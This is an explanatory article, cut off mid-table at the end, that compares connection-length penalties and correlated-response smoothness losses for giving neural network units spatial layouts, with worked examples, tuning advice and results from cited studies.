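# Connection-length penalties and correlated-response losses: two ways to organise a neural network in space

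## What it means to give a network a position in space

An artificial neural network turns one list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, into another, such as a score for each object the photograph might show. It does this with small calculating elements called units. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant (its bias), and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. The result is the unit's response to that input, also called its activation. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as its input. In a fully connected layer, every unit receives all of those activations.

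During training, an optimiser changes every weight slightly, many thousands of times, to lower a loss function that measures how wrong the outputs are on example data. Engineers often add a second term to the loss that favours some sets of weights over others, regardless of whether the outputs are right, which is called regularisation. The simplest form is the L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of all the weights, which drives weights that contribute little towards zero.

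A layout gives every unit a position on a line, on a sheet or in a volume. The position has no effect unless the loss contains a term that depends on it, and researchers have mostly used two such terms. A length penalty increases the loss for each weight according to the distance it spans. A smoothness loss is lower when nearby units respond alike. Both come from the same idea about brains, but the first acts on weights and the second on responses, and they can produce quite different networks.

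### Why an ordinary layer has no near or far

Diagrams show the units of a layer in a column, so the first unit looks closer to the second than to the last. In a fully connected layer, this order is arbitrary. For example, a layer of three units might have two inputs, x1 and x2, and one output. Each unit applies the ReLU function, which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero.

| Unit | Weight from x1 | Weight from x2 | Bias | Weight to output |
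|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 2 | −1 | 2 |

For the input x1 = 1, x2 = 2, the activations are 1, 3 and 3, and the output is 3 − 3 + 6 = 6. If A and C swap places, each keeping its whole row of weights, the output is 6 − 3 + 3, which is still 6. The swap leaves the output unchanged for every other input too, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms.

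This is permutation symmetry. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the general form. If unit j has incoming weights $w_j$, bias $b_j$ and outgoing weights $a_j$, and σ is the fixed function, then for any reordering π

$$\sum_j a_{\pi(j)}\,\sigma(w_{\pi(j)}\cdot x + b_{\pi(j)}) = \sum_j a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x + b_j).$$

The one condition is that all the units in the layer use the same σ. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) point this out in their survey, *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, and credit the observation to Hecht-Nielsen in 1990. Three units have six orderings. For a network with several hidden layers (the layers between input and output), the number of orderings is at least the product of the factorials of the layers' widths, according to *Interfaces and Modules* (2026). A single layer of 100 units has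 more than 10^157.

Image networks are a partial exception. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the picture, and *Interfaces and Modules* notes that permuting the weights within a kernel gives a different convolution. The layer therefore inherits a spatial layout from the image, but the different kernels applied at one spot still have no order among themselves.

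Ordinary regularisation does not break the symmetry either. The L1 penalty on the weights in the table is 13 both before and after the trade. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) conjecture in *Seeing is Believing* that this is why artificial networks are much less modular than brains, where longer connections use more resources.

Half of that conjecture is well supported. In *Growing Brains*, Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023) placed 400 hidden units on a 20 by 20 grid and trained them on 20 small cognitive tasks. They then grouped the units by what they responded to and tested whether members of a group were neighbours. With the L1 penalty alone, or with no regularisation, the groups were as scattered as in 10,000 random reshufflings of the units. With a length penalty plus swaps (exchanges of position between two units), they were clearly more clustered than chance. The other half of the conjecture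 is weaker, because whether a network divides into separately wired groups does not depend on the order of its units. Permutation symmetry therefore cannot prevent modules. At most, it means that ordinary training does not reward them.

### The two spatial terms

In words, the length penalty is the size of each weight times the distance between the two units it connects, summed over all the weights:

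$$L_{\text{length}} = \sum_{i,j} |w_{ij}|\, d_{ij}.$$

Training then minimises the task loss plus this sum times a chosen strength. In the three-unit example, suppose A, B and C are at positions 1, 2 and 3 on a line, with x1 at 1, x2 at 3 and the output at 2. If only sideways distance counts, the penalty is 9. Swapping A and C raises it to 15, even though the network still computes the same function and has the same task loss.

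The smoothness loss starts from activations. Show the network a batch of inputs, record how every unit responds, and for each pair of units in a layer compute the correlation $r_{ij}$ of their responses across the batch. Then compare those correlations with a closeness $c_{ij}$, a number that shrinks as the distance between the two units grows:

$$L_{\text{smooth}} = 1 - \mathrm{Corr}(r_{ij},\, c_{ij}).$$

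The outer correlation runs over all the pairs. The loss is near zero when close pairs respond alike and distant pairs do not.

The length penalty therefore depends on weights and positions, while the smoothness loss depends on activations and positions, and so on the data shown. Suppose one unit outputs the brightness of pixel 1 and another outputs the brightness of pixel 2. Their correlation is +1 on images where the two pixels brighten together and −1 on images where one dims as the other brightens. The length penalty is the same in both cases because the weights have not changed. *Growing Brains* raises a related worry that functional clusters in general may reflect little more than correlations in the inputs, and can vanish when those correlations change.

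There are two smaller differences. The smoothness loss, in this form, concerns distances within one layer, so it fixes only the relative arrangement of the units. Trading A and C, the two ends of an evenly spaced row, leaves every within-layer distance as it was or mirrors it, and the smoothness loss stays put while the length penalty jumps from 9 to 15. (Trading A and B would generally change both.)

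The two losses also differ in whether they depend on the scale of the weights. With ReLU units, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten does not change the network's output. It does not change correlations either, so the smoothness loss stays the same, but the length penalty for unit A at position 1 would rise from 5 to 20.3. A function therefore has no single wire length, and training under a length penalty partly involves finding weights that compute the same function with a lower penalty.

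### Modules and maps are different things

A structural module is a group of units with strong weights among themselves and weak or no weights to the rest of the network. Liu, Gan and Tegmark produced a clear example by training a network to compute two unrelated functions at once, x2² + sin(πx4) and (x1 + x3)³. Under the length penalty, with swaps, the network split into two parallel strands with no visible connections between them. One strand ran from x2 and x4 to the first output, and the other ran from x1 and x3 to the second.

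In a functional map, the inputs that units respond to change gradually with position. The map often contains patches, which are contiguous regions whose units prefer the same kind of input. The classic example of a functional map is in the primary visual cortex of cats and monkeys. A neuron there responds best to edges at a particular angle, and this preferred angle changes smoothly across the surface, except at point-like breaks called pinwheels.

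Maps and modules do not imply each other. The best example of a map without modules is the network described by Margalit, Lee and colleagues in *A Unifying Framework for Functional Organization* (2024). They took a standard image network, gave the units of each convolutional layer after the first fixed positions on a two-dimensional sheet, and trained it with a smoothness loss. An early layer developed a smooth map of edge angles with pinwheels, and a late layer developed patches selective for faces, places and other categories. Because the architecture has no connections within a layer, the units of a face patch are not connected to each other, so the patch cannot be a structural module in that layer. It could still belong to a module that runs through several layers, but the map alone does not show whether it does.

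The best example of modules without a map comes from rodents. In their visual cortex, neurons that prefer different angles are intermingled in what neuroscientists call a salt-and-pepper arrangement. *Visual cortical areas of the mouse* nonetheless describes evidence of fine-scale subnetworks, in which strongly interconnected neurons in the upper layers also receive input from their own subgroup of neurons in layer 4. Some connections from other cells do not follow these subgroups, and *Interneuron and glial mechanisms underlying V1 orientation map dynamics* reports that recent high-resolution recordings show weak clustering at very short range. Even so, a surgeon could not remove one of these subnetworks without also removing its neighbours, which is the problem a layout is supposed to prevent.

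### The wiring-economy argument, and its "if"

The link between smoothness and short wires comes from neuroscience. Axons and dendrites, the brain's wires, fill about 60 per cent of the volume of the cortex, consume energy and delay signals. In *Maps in the Brain*, Chklovskii and Koulakov (2004) argue that evolution should therefore favour whichever arrangement puts connected neurons closest together. They support this with a thought experiment that applies permutation symmetry to the brain. If the neurons of a cortical area were scrambled while every connection stayed intact, the circuit would be the same, so each neuron would respond as it did before. Only the length of the wires would change (leaving aside chemical messengers that diffuse outside the synapses). So if maps exist because they make an animal fitter, they can do so only through wire length.

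Whether keeping wires short produces a map depends on which neurons must connect to each other. In the toy case in *Maps in the Brain*, every neuron belongs to the left or the right eye and must connect to eight others. A fine mixture uses the least wire when four of the eight belong to the neuron's own eye, but stripes of same-eye neurons use less when five do.

Koulakov and Chklovskii (2001), in *Orientation Preference Patterns in Mammalian Visual Cortex*, simulated sheets of up to 3,600 neurons, each tuned to a particular edge angle. They fixed how many connections each neuron needed with others at each difference in angle, then searched for the layout with the least total wire. When neurons connected mostly to others with similar angles, the best layout was a smooth map. As the preference for similar angles narrowed, so that connections to unlike neurons carried relatively more weight,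 pinwheels and breaks appeared.

When neurons connected equally to all angles, a salt-and-pepper layout was optimal, and they give a short proof. Suppose a circle around a neuron is just large enough to hold as many neighbours as the neuron needs connections. Connecting to exactly those neighbours keeps the wiring as short as possible, because any substitute would lie outside the circle. A neuron that needs every angle equally can do this only if the circle contains every angle equally, and a thorough mixture makes this true around every neuron.

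Koulakov and Chklovskii held the connections fixed and looked for the positions that minimised the sum, over all pairs of neurons, of the distance between them multiplied by 1 if they are connected and 0 if not. Replacing the 1 or 0 with the size of the weight gives the length penalty. In a network trained under this penalty, the weights change and the positions are mostly fixed.

The smoothness loss is a further step removed from wire length. Rewarding smoothness can stand in for rewarding short wires if the units that respond alike are the ones that must connect, since placing them together then saves wire. Without that premise, the loss still produces a map, but we can't infer anything about wiring from it. Margalit and colleagues chose this approach for a technical reason. A convolutional network uses the same weights at every point of the image, so adjusting a connection in one place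 adjusts it everywhere. They therefore optimised smoothness first and estimated wire length afterwards. The elastic net, an older model of cortical maps, made a similar substitution in its original version, which penalised placing neurons with uncorrelated activity side by side. Chklovskii and Koulakov remark that its inventors justified the choice by computational convenience. They add that because the penalty stops growing beyond a certain distance, its best solution is often to split the cortex into two large single-eye territories.

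The premise looks broadly right in real brains, at least in mice. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* finds that neurons with similar responses connect preferentially, within and across layers and areas, and that recurrent artificial networks (whose units feed back into one another) develop a similar bias when trained on a simple classification task. But mice also have the salt-and-pepper layout, which the wiring argument predicts only where connections show no preference for angle. So a like-to-like bias in the wiring does not guarantee a map. A weak preference may not be enough to produce one, as the step from four-and-four to five-and-three suggests.

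The premise is less certain for artificial networks. In a feedforward network, signals run only from one layer to the next, so the premise has to concern units in successive layers. A unit that compares two quantities needs connections to both, however differently they behave. Whether the premise holds in a particular trained network has to be measured.

The practical appeal of organising a network in space is that it could make individual abilities easier to remove. If one ability depended on a group of units with few connections to the rest of the network, an engineer could delete the group and have some reason to expect everything else to survive. But separate wiring alone does not guarantee this. When Liu, Gan and Tegmark trained a network to add numbers modulo 59, it formed three parallel modules whose outputs combined like votes, and removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100 per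 cent to between 15 and 34 per cent.

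## Writing and tuning a penalty on connection length

The length penalty goes back to at least the early 1990s. Jacobs and Jordan (1992), in *Computational Consequences of a Bias toward Short Connections*, asked whether the modular organisation of the adult brain could develop from a simple preference for short connections. They gave units positions in space and added to the training error a penalty that grew with each weight's size and the distance it spanned. In one simulation, the network had to identify a pattern with one group of output units and report its location with another. They placed the two groups apart, and the network became organised in space according to whether units carried "what" or "where" information.

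They reported both modules and maps. Their networks tended to split tasks into subtasks, and the subsystems of recurrent networks became less entangled. The units also connected mostly to nearby units on either side, and the networks developed features that neuroscientists usually associate with topographic maps.

A length penalty also makes connections scarce, so some of its modules may come from scarcity, with distance determining where in the layout they end up. In *Understanding the Advantages of Modularity in Neural Systems*, Bullinaria simulated the evolution of networks for a what-and-where task with nine patterns that could each appear in nine positions, selecting the networks that learned fastest. When each layer could connect fully to the next, the selected networks shared all their hidden units between the two tasks. When he allowed only a fraction of the possible connections,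 the number of shared units fell almost linearly, reaching about zero at half of full connectivity. These networks had no positions or lengths, so distance could not have caused the drop.

### The penalty in brain-inspired modular training

The version that later researchers have built on is brain-inspired modular training (BIMT), which Liu and colleagues introduced in *Seeing is Believing*. To apply it to a fully connected network, put each layer in a horizontal row and stack the rows a distance $y_*$ apart. Let $x$ run from 0 at the left end of a row to 1 at the right end, and space the units evenly. The connection from unit $j$ in one row to unit $k$ in the next then has length

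$$d_{jk} = A\,|x_j - x_k| + y_*,$$

where $A$ is the width of the rows. The training loss is

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{task}} + \lambda\Big(\sum d_{jk}\,|w_{jk}| + \sum y_*\,|b_k|\Big).$$

The first sum runs over every weight in the network and the second over every bias, so a bias costs as much as a straight connection of the same size. The distances do not change during training. A program can compute them once and store them in an array of the same shape as the weights. (BIMT also swaps units during training, by exchanging their weights and leaving the positions alone.)

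The paper's coordinate formulas contain a mistake. The position formula already stretches $x$ to run from 0 to $A$, and the distance formula multiplies by $A$ again. Code that copied both would make the rows $A^2$ wide instead of $A$, which is 4 instead of 2 at the setting Liu and colleagues used.

The three settings $A$, $y_*$ and $\lambda$ amount to two choices, because doubling $A$ and $y_*$ while halving $\lambda$ leaves the loss unchanged. The choices are $\lambda y_*$, which sets the penalty on every weight regardless of connection length, and $\lambda A$, which sets the extra penalty for crossing the full width. With $A = 0$ the penalty becomes an ordinary L1 penalty. Liu and colleagues kept $A$ at 2 and set $y_*$ to 0.1 for fitting formulas and 0.5 for adding numbers modulo 59. The penalty on the longest possible connection was therefore 21 times that on a straight one of equal weight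 for formula fitting, and 5 times for modular addition.

They also mention measuring length in a straight line, as $\sqrt{A^2 (x_j-x_k)^2 + y_*^2}$, which penalises small sideways steps less. With $A = 2$ and $y_* = 0.1$, moving one end of a vertical connection sideways by a hundredth of the width makes it 20 per cent longer under the BIMT formula but only 2 per cent longer when measured in a straight line.

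### The threshold for keeping a connection

Suppose one weight is currently zero. Let $g$ be the gradient of the task loss with respect to that weight, meaning the change in task loss per unit change in the weight. If the optimiser moves the weight to a small value $\varepsilon$, the task loss changes by about $g\varepsilon$ and the penalty rises by $\lambda d|\varepsilon|$. Choosing the better sign for $\varepsilon$ lowers the task loss by about $|g||\varepsilon|$. The move therefore reduces the total loss only if

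$$|g| > \lambda d.$$

Otherwise, zero is the best value in the neighbourhood, and the weight stays there.

With $A = 2$, $y_* = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, a straight connection has length 0.1 and a threshold of 0.001. A connection across the full width has length 2.1 and a threshold of 0.021. If the task gradient is 0.01 for both, the optimiser will grow the straight connection and leave the long one at zero.

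A similar rule applies to nonzero weights. Training settles where the slopes of the task loss and the penalty cancel, so $|g| = \lambda d$. In a fully trained network, the task loss must therefore be 21 times as sensitive to a full-width weight as to a straight one.

This derivation assumes that the optimiser can hold a weight at exactly zero, but ordinary gradient methods rarely do. The weight instead moves back and forth across zero by roughly the size of one update. One remedy is to delete weights below a small cut-off in magnitude after training. Another is to apply the penalty as a separate step after each gradient update, which moves every weight towards zero by $\eta\lambda d$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and stops at zero rather than crossing it. With plain gradient descent, this second method reproduces the threshold exactly, because the gradient update moves a zero weight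 by $\eta|g|$ and the penalty step cancels that move whenever $|g| \le \lambda d$.

Liu and colleagues trained with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Their diagrams show every weight as a line whose thickness is proportional to the weight's size, and they look sparse because the thinnest lines are invisible. The weights in a blank region are therefore small, but not necessarily zero.

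### The schedule and its cost in accuracy

BIMT changes $\lambda$ during training. For the formulas, Liu and colleagues used 0.001 for the first 5,000 steps, 0.01 for the next 10,000 and 0.001 for the last 5,000. For modular addition, they followed the same pattern with $\lambda$ values a hundred times larger.

A simple model shows why it helps to reduce the penalty at the end of training. Suppose the task loss is smallest when a weight $w$ equals $w_0$, and is $\tfrac12(w-w_0)^2$ near that value. Adding the penalty moves the best value of a positive weight from $w_0$ to $w_0 - \lambda d$, or to zero if that would be negative. Even the weights that the network needs are therefore too small, and reducing $\lambda$ to a tenth reduces this error by the same factor.

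The threshold also falls to a tenth, so some individual weights can grow back, but a unit that has lost all its weights and its bias cannot recover. The gradient on its incoming weights is proportional to its outgoing weights, which are zero. The gradient on its outgoing weights is proportional to its activation, which is also zero for both ReLU and SiLU, the smoother function that Liu and colleagues used. The middle phase can therefore remove whole units permanently, or almost permanently if their weights only stay close to zero, while the last phase repairs the weights that remain.

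Pruning can begin before $\lambda$ rises. In a small test called two moons, the network has to separate two interlocking crescents of points. It was already losing connections between steps 1,000 and 3,000, while $\lambda$ was still 0.001, and it finished with six useful hidden units. For images and a small transformer (the type of network behind language models), Liu and colleagues raised $\lambda$ in stages and never lowered it, training for 10,000 steps each at 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.3, with no repair phase.

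They compared each task with and without BIMT:

| Task | Measure | Without BIMT | With BIMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent formulas | Loss | 0.0058 | 0.0074 |
| Three formulas with shared terms | Loss | 0.000011 | 0.000085 |
| One nested formula | Loss | 0.00012 | 0.0013 |
| Two moons | Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Addition modulo 59 | Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Combining permutations of four objects | Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
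| Inferring a slope from one example (transformer) | Loss | 0.000072 | 0.00018 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Accuracy | 98.5% | 98.0% |

Liu and colleagues call the drop modest or absent. That is fair for the classification tasks, although the error rate on digits rises by a third, from 1.5 to 2.0 per cent. On the formulas, the loss stays small but grows by a factor of 1.3 to 11. Shrunken weights do more damage there because the output has to match an exact value, whereas a classifier only has to give the right class the highest score. The networks without BIMT were dense, so the drop in the table reflects both removing connections and favouring short ones.

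### Absolute, squared and logarithmic penalties

Nothing forces the penalty to grow in proportion to the weight. A common alternative squares both the weight and the distance, giving $\lambda d^2 w^2$. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, used a logarithm:

$$\lambda \sum \log\big(1 + (d_{ij} - d_s)\,|w_{ij}|\big),$$

where $d_s$ is a constant that they subtract from every distance.

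The same simple model shows how these forms differ. The table gives the final value of one weight that would be 1 or 0.02 without the penalty, for a connection length of 0.1 or 2.1, with $\lambda = 0.01$ and $d_s = 0$.

| Penalty | Task prefers 1, straight | Task prefers 1, full width | Task prefers 0.02, straight | Task prefers 0.02, full width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute, $\lambda d\lvert w\rvert$ | 0.999 | 0.979 | 0.019 | 0 |
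| Squared, $\lambda d^2w^2$ | 1.000 | 0.919 | 0.020 | 0.018 |
| Logarithmic, $\lambda\log(1+d\lvert w\rvert)$ | 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.019 | 0 |

The squared penalty never produces a zero in this model. Its slope is $2\lambda d^2 w$, which vanishes as the weight approaches zero, so even a tiny task gradient keeps the weight from reaching zero. The penalty multiplies every weight by $1/(1+2\lambda d^2)$, so the strong long connection shrinks far more in absolute terms than the weak one. Squaring the distance also raises the penalty ratio between the longest and shortest connections from 21 to 441. The squared penalty may be acceptable in a model of the cortex where a general tendency towards short connections is enough. It is a poor choice for someone who wants to cut a module out, because many weak connections will still cross the module's boundary.

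The logarithmic penalty has the same slope at zero as the absolute one, so it can produce exact zeros under the same threshold rule, with $d - d_s$ in place of $d$. Its slope falls as the weight grows, so large weights shrink very little. Soligo and colleagues chose it to concentrate weight in fewer connections. An absolute penalty is the same for two weights of 1 as for one weight of 2. With $d - d_s = 1$, the logarithmic penalty is 1.39 for the pair and 1.10 for the single weight. However, the logarithmic penalty is concave in the weight's magnitude, so when it is strong, a weight can get stuck at zero even though a much larger value would give a lower total loss.

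The constant $d_s$ does the job that a small $y_*$ does in BIMT. Soligo and colleagues placed their layers 1 apart and made each layer 1 wide, so that lengths range only from 1 to about 1.4. Subtracting 0.9, for example, would leave a range from 0.1 to about 0.5. The constant must stay below the shortest distance, since a negative $d - d_s$ would reward large weights. (Their printed distance formula adds the heights of the two layers where it should subtract them. Taken literally, it would make the same connection more expensive in each later layer.)

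Soligo and colleagues also handled shrinkage differently. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, to train networks to move through small grid worlds. The penalty applied only to the network that chose the actions, and its strength rose steadily from zero to the target between 20 and 30 per cent of the way through training. After 4 million frames, they deleted weights smaller than 1 per cent of the largest in their layer, along with units whose total weight fell below a similar limit. They then trained for another 2 million frames with no penalty, which removed the pressure that shrinks the remaining weights. The last phase of BIMT only reduces this pressure. Soligo and colleagues found that their schedule improved both performance and modularity.

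### Distance within one recurrent sheet

In a recurrent network, the penalty can apply inside a single layer. For the grid of hidden units in *Growing Brains*, Liu and colleagues set the sides to length 1 and used the loss

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{task}} + \lambda\Big(\sum_{\text{all}} |w| + A \sum_{\text{recurrent}} D_{ij}\,|w_{ij}|\Big).$$

The first sum covers every weight and bias, including those on the inputs and outputs. The second covers only the connections between hidden units, and $D_{ij}$ is the distance between two units measured along the grid lines. The constant 1, which applies regardless of distance, has the same role as $y_*$. The penalty on input and output weights doesn't depend on where they attach, so it constrains where hidden units lie relative to each other but does not tie any group to a particular side of the sheet.

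With $A = 1$ and $\lambda = 10^{-5}$, the threshold is 0.00001 for a unit's connection to itself and 0.000029 for a connection between opposite corners. These figures use distances calculated from the stated positions. The printed formula for $D$ divides by 400 where the positions imply 20, and would penalise the longest connection less than 10 per cent more than the shortest. Liu and colleagues report a cluster of fairly strong connections at distances around 0.6, which the printed formula could not produce, so the 400 is probably a misprint.

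That cluster also shows that the penalty does not eliminate long connections. Most weights decayed quickly with distance, but some long connections survived, and Liu and colleagues suggest that these link different modules.

Their first set of 20 tasks was a weak test of the method because a network can solve all of them using only connections from hidden units to themselves, which have no length. They therefore repeated the experiment on 84 tasks that need connections among several units, this time with the hidden units in a line, and again found that units with similar functions sat together.

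### How tuning goes wrong

The value of $\lambda$ does not carry over from one task to another. Its peak was 0.01 for the formulas, 1 for modular addition and 0.00001 in the recurrent network. The threshold depends on how $\lambda d$ compares with the task gradient, whose size depends on the task, the loss function and the width of the network. A new project therefore needs to sweep $\lambda$ over several powers of ten, keeping the ratio of $A$ to $y_*$ fixed and recording task performance at each value.

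The sweep should include several random starts at each $\lambda$. When Liu and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of only 0.000001 to the initial weights for modular addition, the connections from the second hidden layer to the output changed quite a lot, although the modules mostly stayed in place. With only one run per $\lambda$, you could easily mistake an effect of the random start for an effect of the penalty.

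**If $\lambda$ is too high, the network stops doing part of its task.** Soligo and colleagues measured this in three grid worlds, averaging over ten runs. At the strength where modules first appeared, the agents' success rate had fallen by 11.4 per cent in a flat world with moving obstacles and by 12.5 per cent in a three-dimensional version, but by only 0.8 per cent in a world where the agent had to reach the correct one of two keys.

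More worryingly, at higher penalty strengths the modules became fully independent in both obstacle worlds, and the networks relied increasingly on the position of the goal over the positions of the obstacles. An input that matters only occasionally produces a smaller average gradient, so its connections can fall below the threshold first. A complete split may therefore mean that the network has lost an ability that used to link the modules. In the key world, at every strength tested, both modules kept using the input that identified the correct key, because the task is impossible without it.

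**If $y_*$ is too small, straight connections are barely penalised.** Their threshold, $\lambda y_*$, approaches zero, so useless straight weights and biases remain. The penalty on long connections also weakens, because training can rescale a ReLU unit's weights without changing the output. Suppose a unit has one incoming weight $u$ over distance $d_1$ and one outgoing weight $v$ over distance $d_2$, both weights are positive, and we ignore the bias. If $uv$ must equal 1, the penalty $d_1u + d_2v$ is smallest when $u = \sqrt{d_2/d_1}$, where it equals $2\sqrt{d_1d_2}$.

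With $y_* = 0.1$, a route that goes straight up and then across the full width has a penalty of 2.2 if both weights are 1. Rescaling the weights to 4.6 on the straight connection and 0.22 on the long one lowers the penalty to 0.92. With $y_* = 0.001$, the rescaled penalty is only 0.09. The optimiser can therefore reduce the penalty by putting a large weight on the straight connection and a tiny one on the long connection, while the signal still crosses the whole network. Layers that normalise their input, by rescaling activations to a standard spread, make the problem worse. All the weights feeding such a layer can shrink together with almost no effect on the output, which lowers the penalty without removing any connections.

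If $y_*$ is too large compared with $A$, distance hardly affects the cost and the result is close to plain L1 training.

**Units at the edges tend to become inactive.** In *Growing Brains*, Liu and colleagues found that training pruned the edges of the sheet and left about 100 important units out of 400, concentrated in the middle. This is at least partly because units near the edges are farther from the others on average. On a square with sides of length 1, the average distance to the rest of the sheet, measured along the grid lines, is 0.5 from the centre and 1.0 from a corner. With $A = 1$, the average penalty per unit of recurrent weight is therefore 1.5 at the centre and 2.0 in a corner. If the remaining units are enough for the task, the inactive border only wastes memory. If they aren't, one fix is to measure distances as though opposite edges were joined, which gives every position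 the same average distance.

An empty border in the input layer can come from the data rather than from the penalty on length. When Liu, Gan and Tegmark used BIMT to train a network on handwritten digits, it removed the connections from pixels at the edge of the picture. Those pixels are always zero, so their weights never receive a task gradient, and any penalty above zero would remove those weights wherever the pixels were.

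### The size of the networks

All of these networks are tiny by current standards. The experiments in *Seeing is Believing* ran on a laptop-class processor, usually finishing within minutes and always within two hours. Its transformer had two layers, each 32 units wide. The recurrent sheet had 160,000 connections among its hidden units. In 2025, Soligo and colleagues still used two hidden layers of 32 units.

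Computing the penalty is unlikely to prevent larger trials, because it takes one multiplication per weight and a stored table of distances. In the grid-world experiments, the penalty and the swaps together lengthened training by 17 per cent on average, mostly because of the penalty. At the strength where modules emerged, the finished networks had between 89 and 96.5 per cent fewer parameters than networks trained without the penalty.

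The harder problem is whether a large network can work well without the connections the penalty removes. Liu and colleagues left open whether BIMT still works at larger scales, and asked whether fine-tuning with it could make an existing language model easier to interpret. The units in an existing model would be in arbitrary order, so many of its useful connections would be long, and the penalty would at first work against much of what the model had learned.

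## Writing and tuning a loss on correlated responses

The smoothness loss began as part of a model of how monkeys recognise faces. In the inferior temporal cortex, an area late in the monkey's visual system, neurons that respond more to faces than to other objects sit together in patches. Lee and DiCarlo (2018) noted in *Topographic Deep Artificial Neural Networks (TDANNs) predict face selectivity topography* that image networks were the best available predictors of how neurons in the visual system respond, but lacked topography. In *Topographic deep artificial neural networks reproduce the hallmarks*, Lee, Margalit and colleagues (2020) then trained networks to recognise objects while minimising a stand-in for wiring length within the layers that model this area. Face units formed patches, and their clustering matched the monkey data. The patches appeared after training on a range of natural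 images but not after highly unnatural training, so they depended on the data as well as the loss.

### From a batch of inputs to one number

The calculation has the same five steps in most versions:

1. Run a batch of inputs through the network and record the activation of every unit for every input.
2. Choose a neighbourhood, which is a small region of the layout.
3. For each pair of units in the neighbourhood, compute the Pearson correlation r of their activations across the batch. It is +1 if the two activations rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 if they have no linear relation, and −1 if one falls in proportion as the other rises.
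4. For the same pairs, compute closeness as the inverse distance D = 1/(d + 1), where d is the distance between the units.
5. Compare the list of r values with the list of D values, multiply the result by a chosen weight α, and add it to the task loss.

The positions stay fixed during this phase of training, so the optimiser can lower the new term only by changing the weights that produce the activations.

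Two problems can arise in step 3. For two unrelated units, the correlation measured on n independent inputs typically differs from zero by about $1/\sqrt{n}$. That is 0.04 for a batch of 512 and 0.18 for a batch of 32, so small batches make the loss noisy. The correlation is also undefined for a ReLU unit that outputs zero for the whole batch, because the formula divides by the spread of the unit's activations, which is zero. Adding a small constant to the denominator prevents the division by zero.

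### Absolute and relative forms

For a neighbourhood with P pairs of units, the absolute form of the loss, which Lee and colleagues introduced, is the average gap between correlation and inverse distance:

$$L_{\text{abs}} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} |r_p - D_p|.$$

Margalit and colleagues replaced it with the relative form, $L_{\text{rel}} = 1 - \mathrm{corr}(r, D)$.

Suppose units A, B and C are at positions 0, 1 and 3 on a line. For a batch of four images, A's activations are 1, 2, 3 and 4; B's are 1, 3, 2 and 4; and C's are 2, 4, 1 and 3.

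| Pair | Distance d | Inverse distance D | Correlation r |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.50 | 0.8 |
| B and C | 2 | 0.33 | 0.6 |
| A and C | 3 | 0.25 | 0.0 |

The absolute loss is 0.27 and the relative loss is 0.11. If B and C trade places, the most similar pair becomes the most distant one. This raises the absolute loss to 0.44 and the relative loss to almost 2, its maximum.

A change of scale affects the two forms differently. Dividing every distance by 100 keeps the shape of the layout but puts all three values of D between 0.97 and 0.99. The absolute loss rises from 0.27 to 0.51, and it can reach zero only if all three units become nearly identical. The relative loss falls slightly, to 0.04, because the order and rough spacing of the correlations still fit.

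This matters when a network's layers differ in physical size. Margalit and colleagues scaled each layer's sheet to the brain area it models, so their neighbourhoods range from 47 micrometres across in the earliest layers to 31 millimetres in the latest. If d is in millimetres, every pair in the smallest neighbourhoods has a D of at least 0.94, while two units 16 millimetres apart in the largest have a D of 0.06. Margalit and colleagues found that, in layers with short distances, training could minimise the absolute loss only by making the correlations pathologically high.

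They compared the two forms in otherwise similar networks, using a smoothness score that rises as nearby units become more alike in tuning than distant ones:

| Measure | Relative form | Absolute form |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothness of the edge-angle map, early layer | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Pinwheel density, early layer | 2.14 | 0.89 |
| Smoothness of the face map, late layer | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| Mean number of category patches, late layer | 1.2 | 0.08 |

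The difference in pinwheels was not statistically significant and could be chance, but the other three differences were significant. The relative form also gave slightly better object recognition.

However, the comparison used the same α for both forms, a value Margalit and colleagues had chosen to suit the relative form. The absolute form can produce patches, and did in the 2020 networks, where it was applied only to late layers. The stronger argument for the relative form is that a single α can work for layers of very different sizes.

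A weakness of the relative loss is that it constrains only the pattern of correlations, not their size. If the three correlations in the example were 0.98, 0.96 and 0.90 instead of 0.8, 0.6 and 0, the loss would still be 0.11. A low loss therefore doesn't guarantee that distant units respond in usefully different ways.

### Settings and costs in two networks

Margalit and colleagues trained a vision network called TDANN, short for topographic deep artificial neural network. It is based on ResNet-18, a standard image network. Its task loss is SimCLR, which uses no labels and rewards similar outputs for two altered copies of one photograph and different outputs for different photographs. The spatial loss applies to eight layers, with α = 0.25 in each. In practice it has to be computed within neighbourhoods, because a layer of 100,352 units has about 5 billion pairs.

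To measure how much the spatial loss reduced accuracy, they froze the finished network and trained a linear classifier on its outputs to name the object in each picture. The median accuracy over five networks was 43.9 per cent with the spatial loss and 48.5 per cent without it. That is nearly a tenth fewer correct answers, though they describe the accuracy as only slightly lower.

Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, applied the same idea to a language model about the size of the small version of GPT-2. They arranged the 784 outputs of every attention and feedforward layer on a 28 by 28 grid, in a different random order for each layer, and used the loss

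$$L = \tfrac12\big(1 - \mathrm{corr}(r, D)\big),$$

with α = 2.5. The factor of one half keeps the loss between 0 and 1. For each batch, they averaged it over five randomly chosen neighbourhoods of radius 5, measuring distance as the larger of the horizontal and vertical offsets. A full neighbourhood is thus 11 by 11 units and has 7,260 pairs, compared with 306,936 in the whole layer. The size and number of neighbourhoods had little effect on either task performance or the maps.

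| | TDANN | TopoLM |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Matching altered copies of images | Predicting the next token of text |
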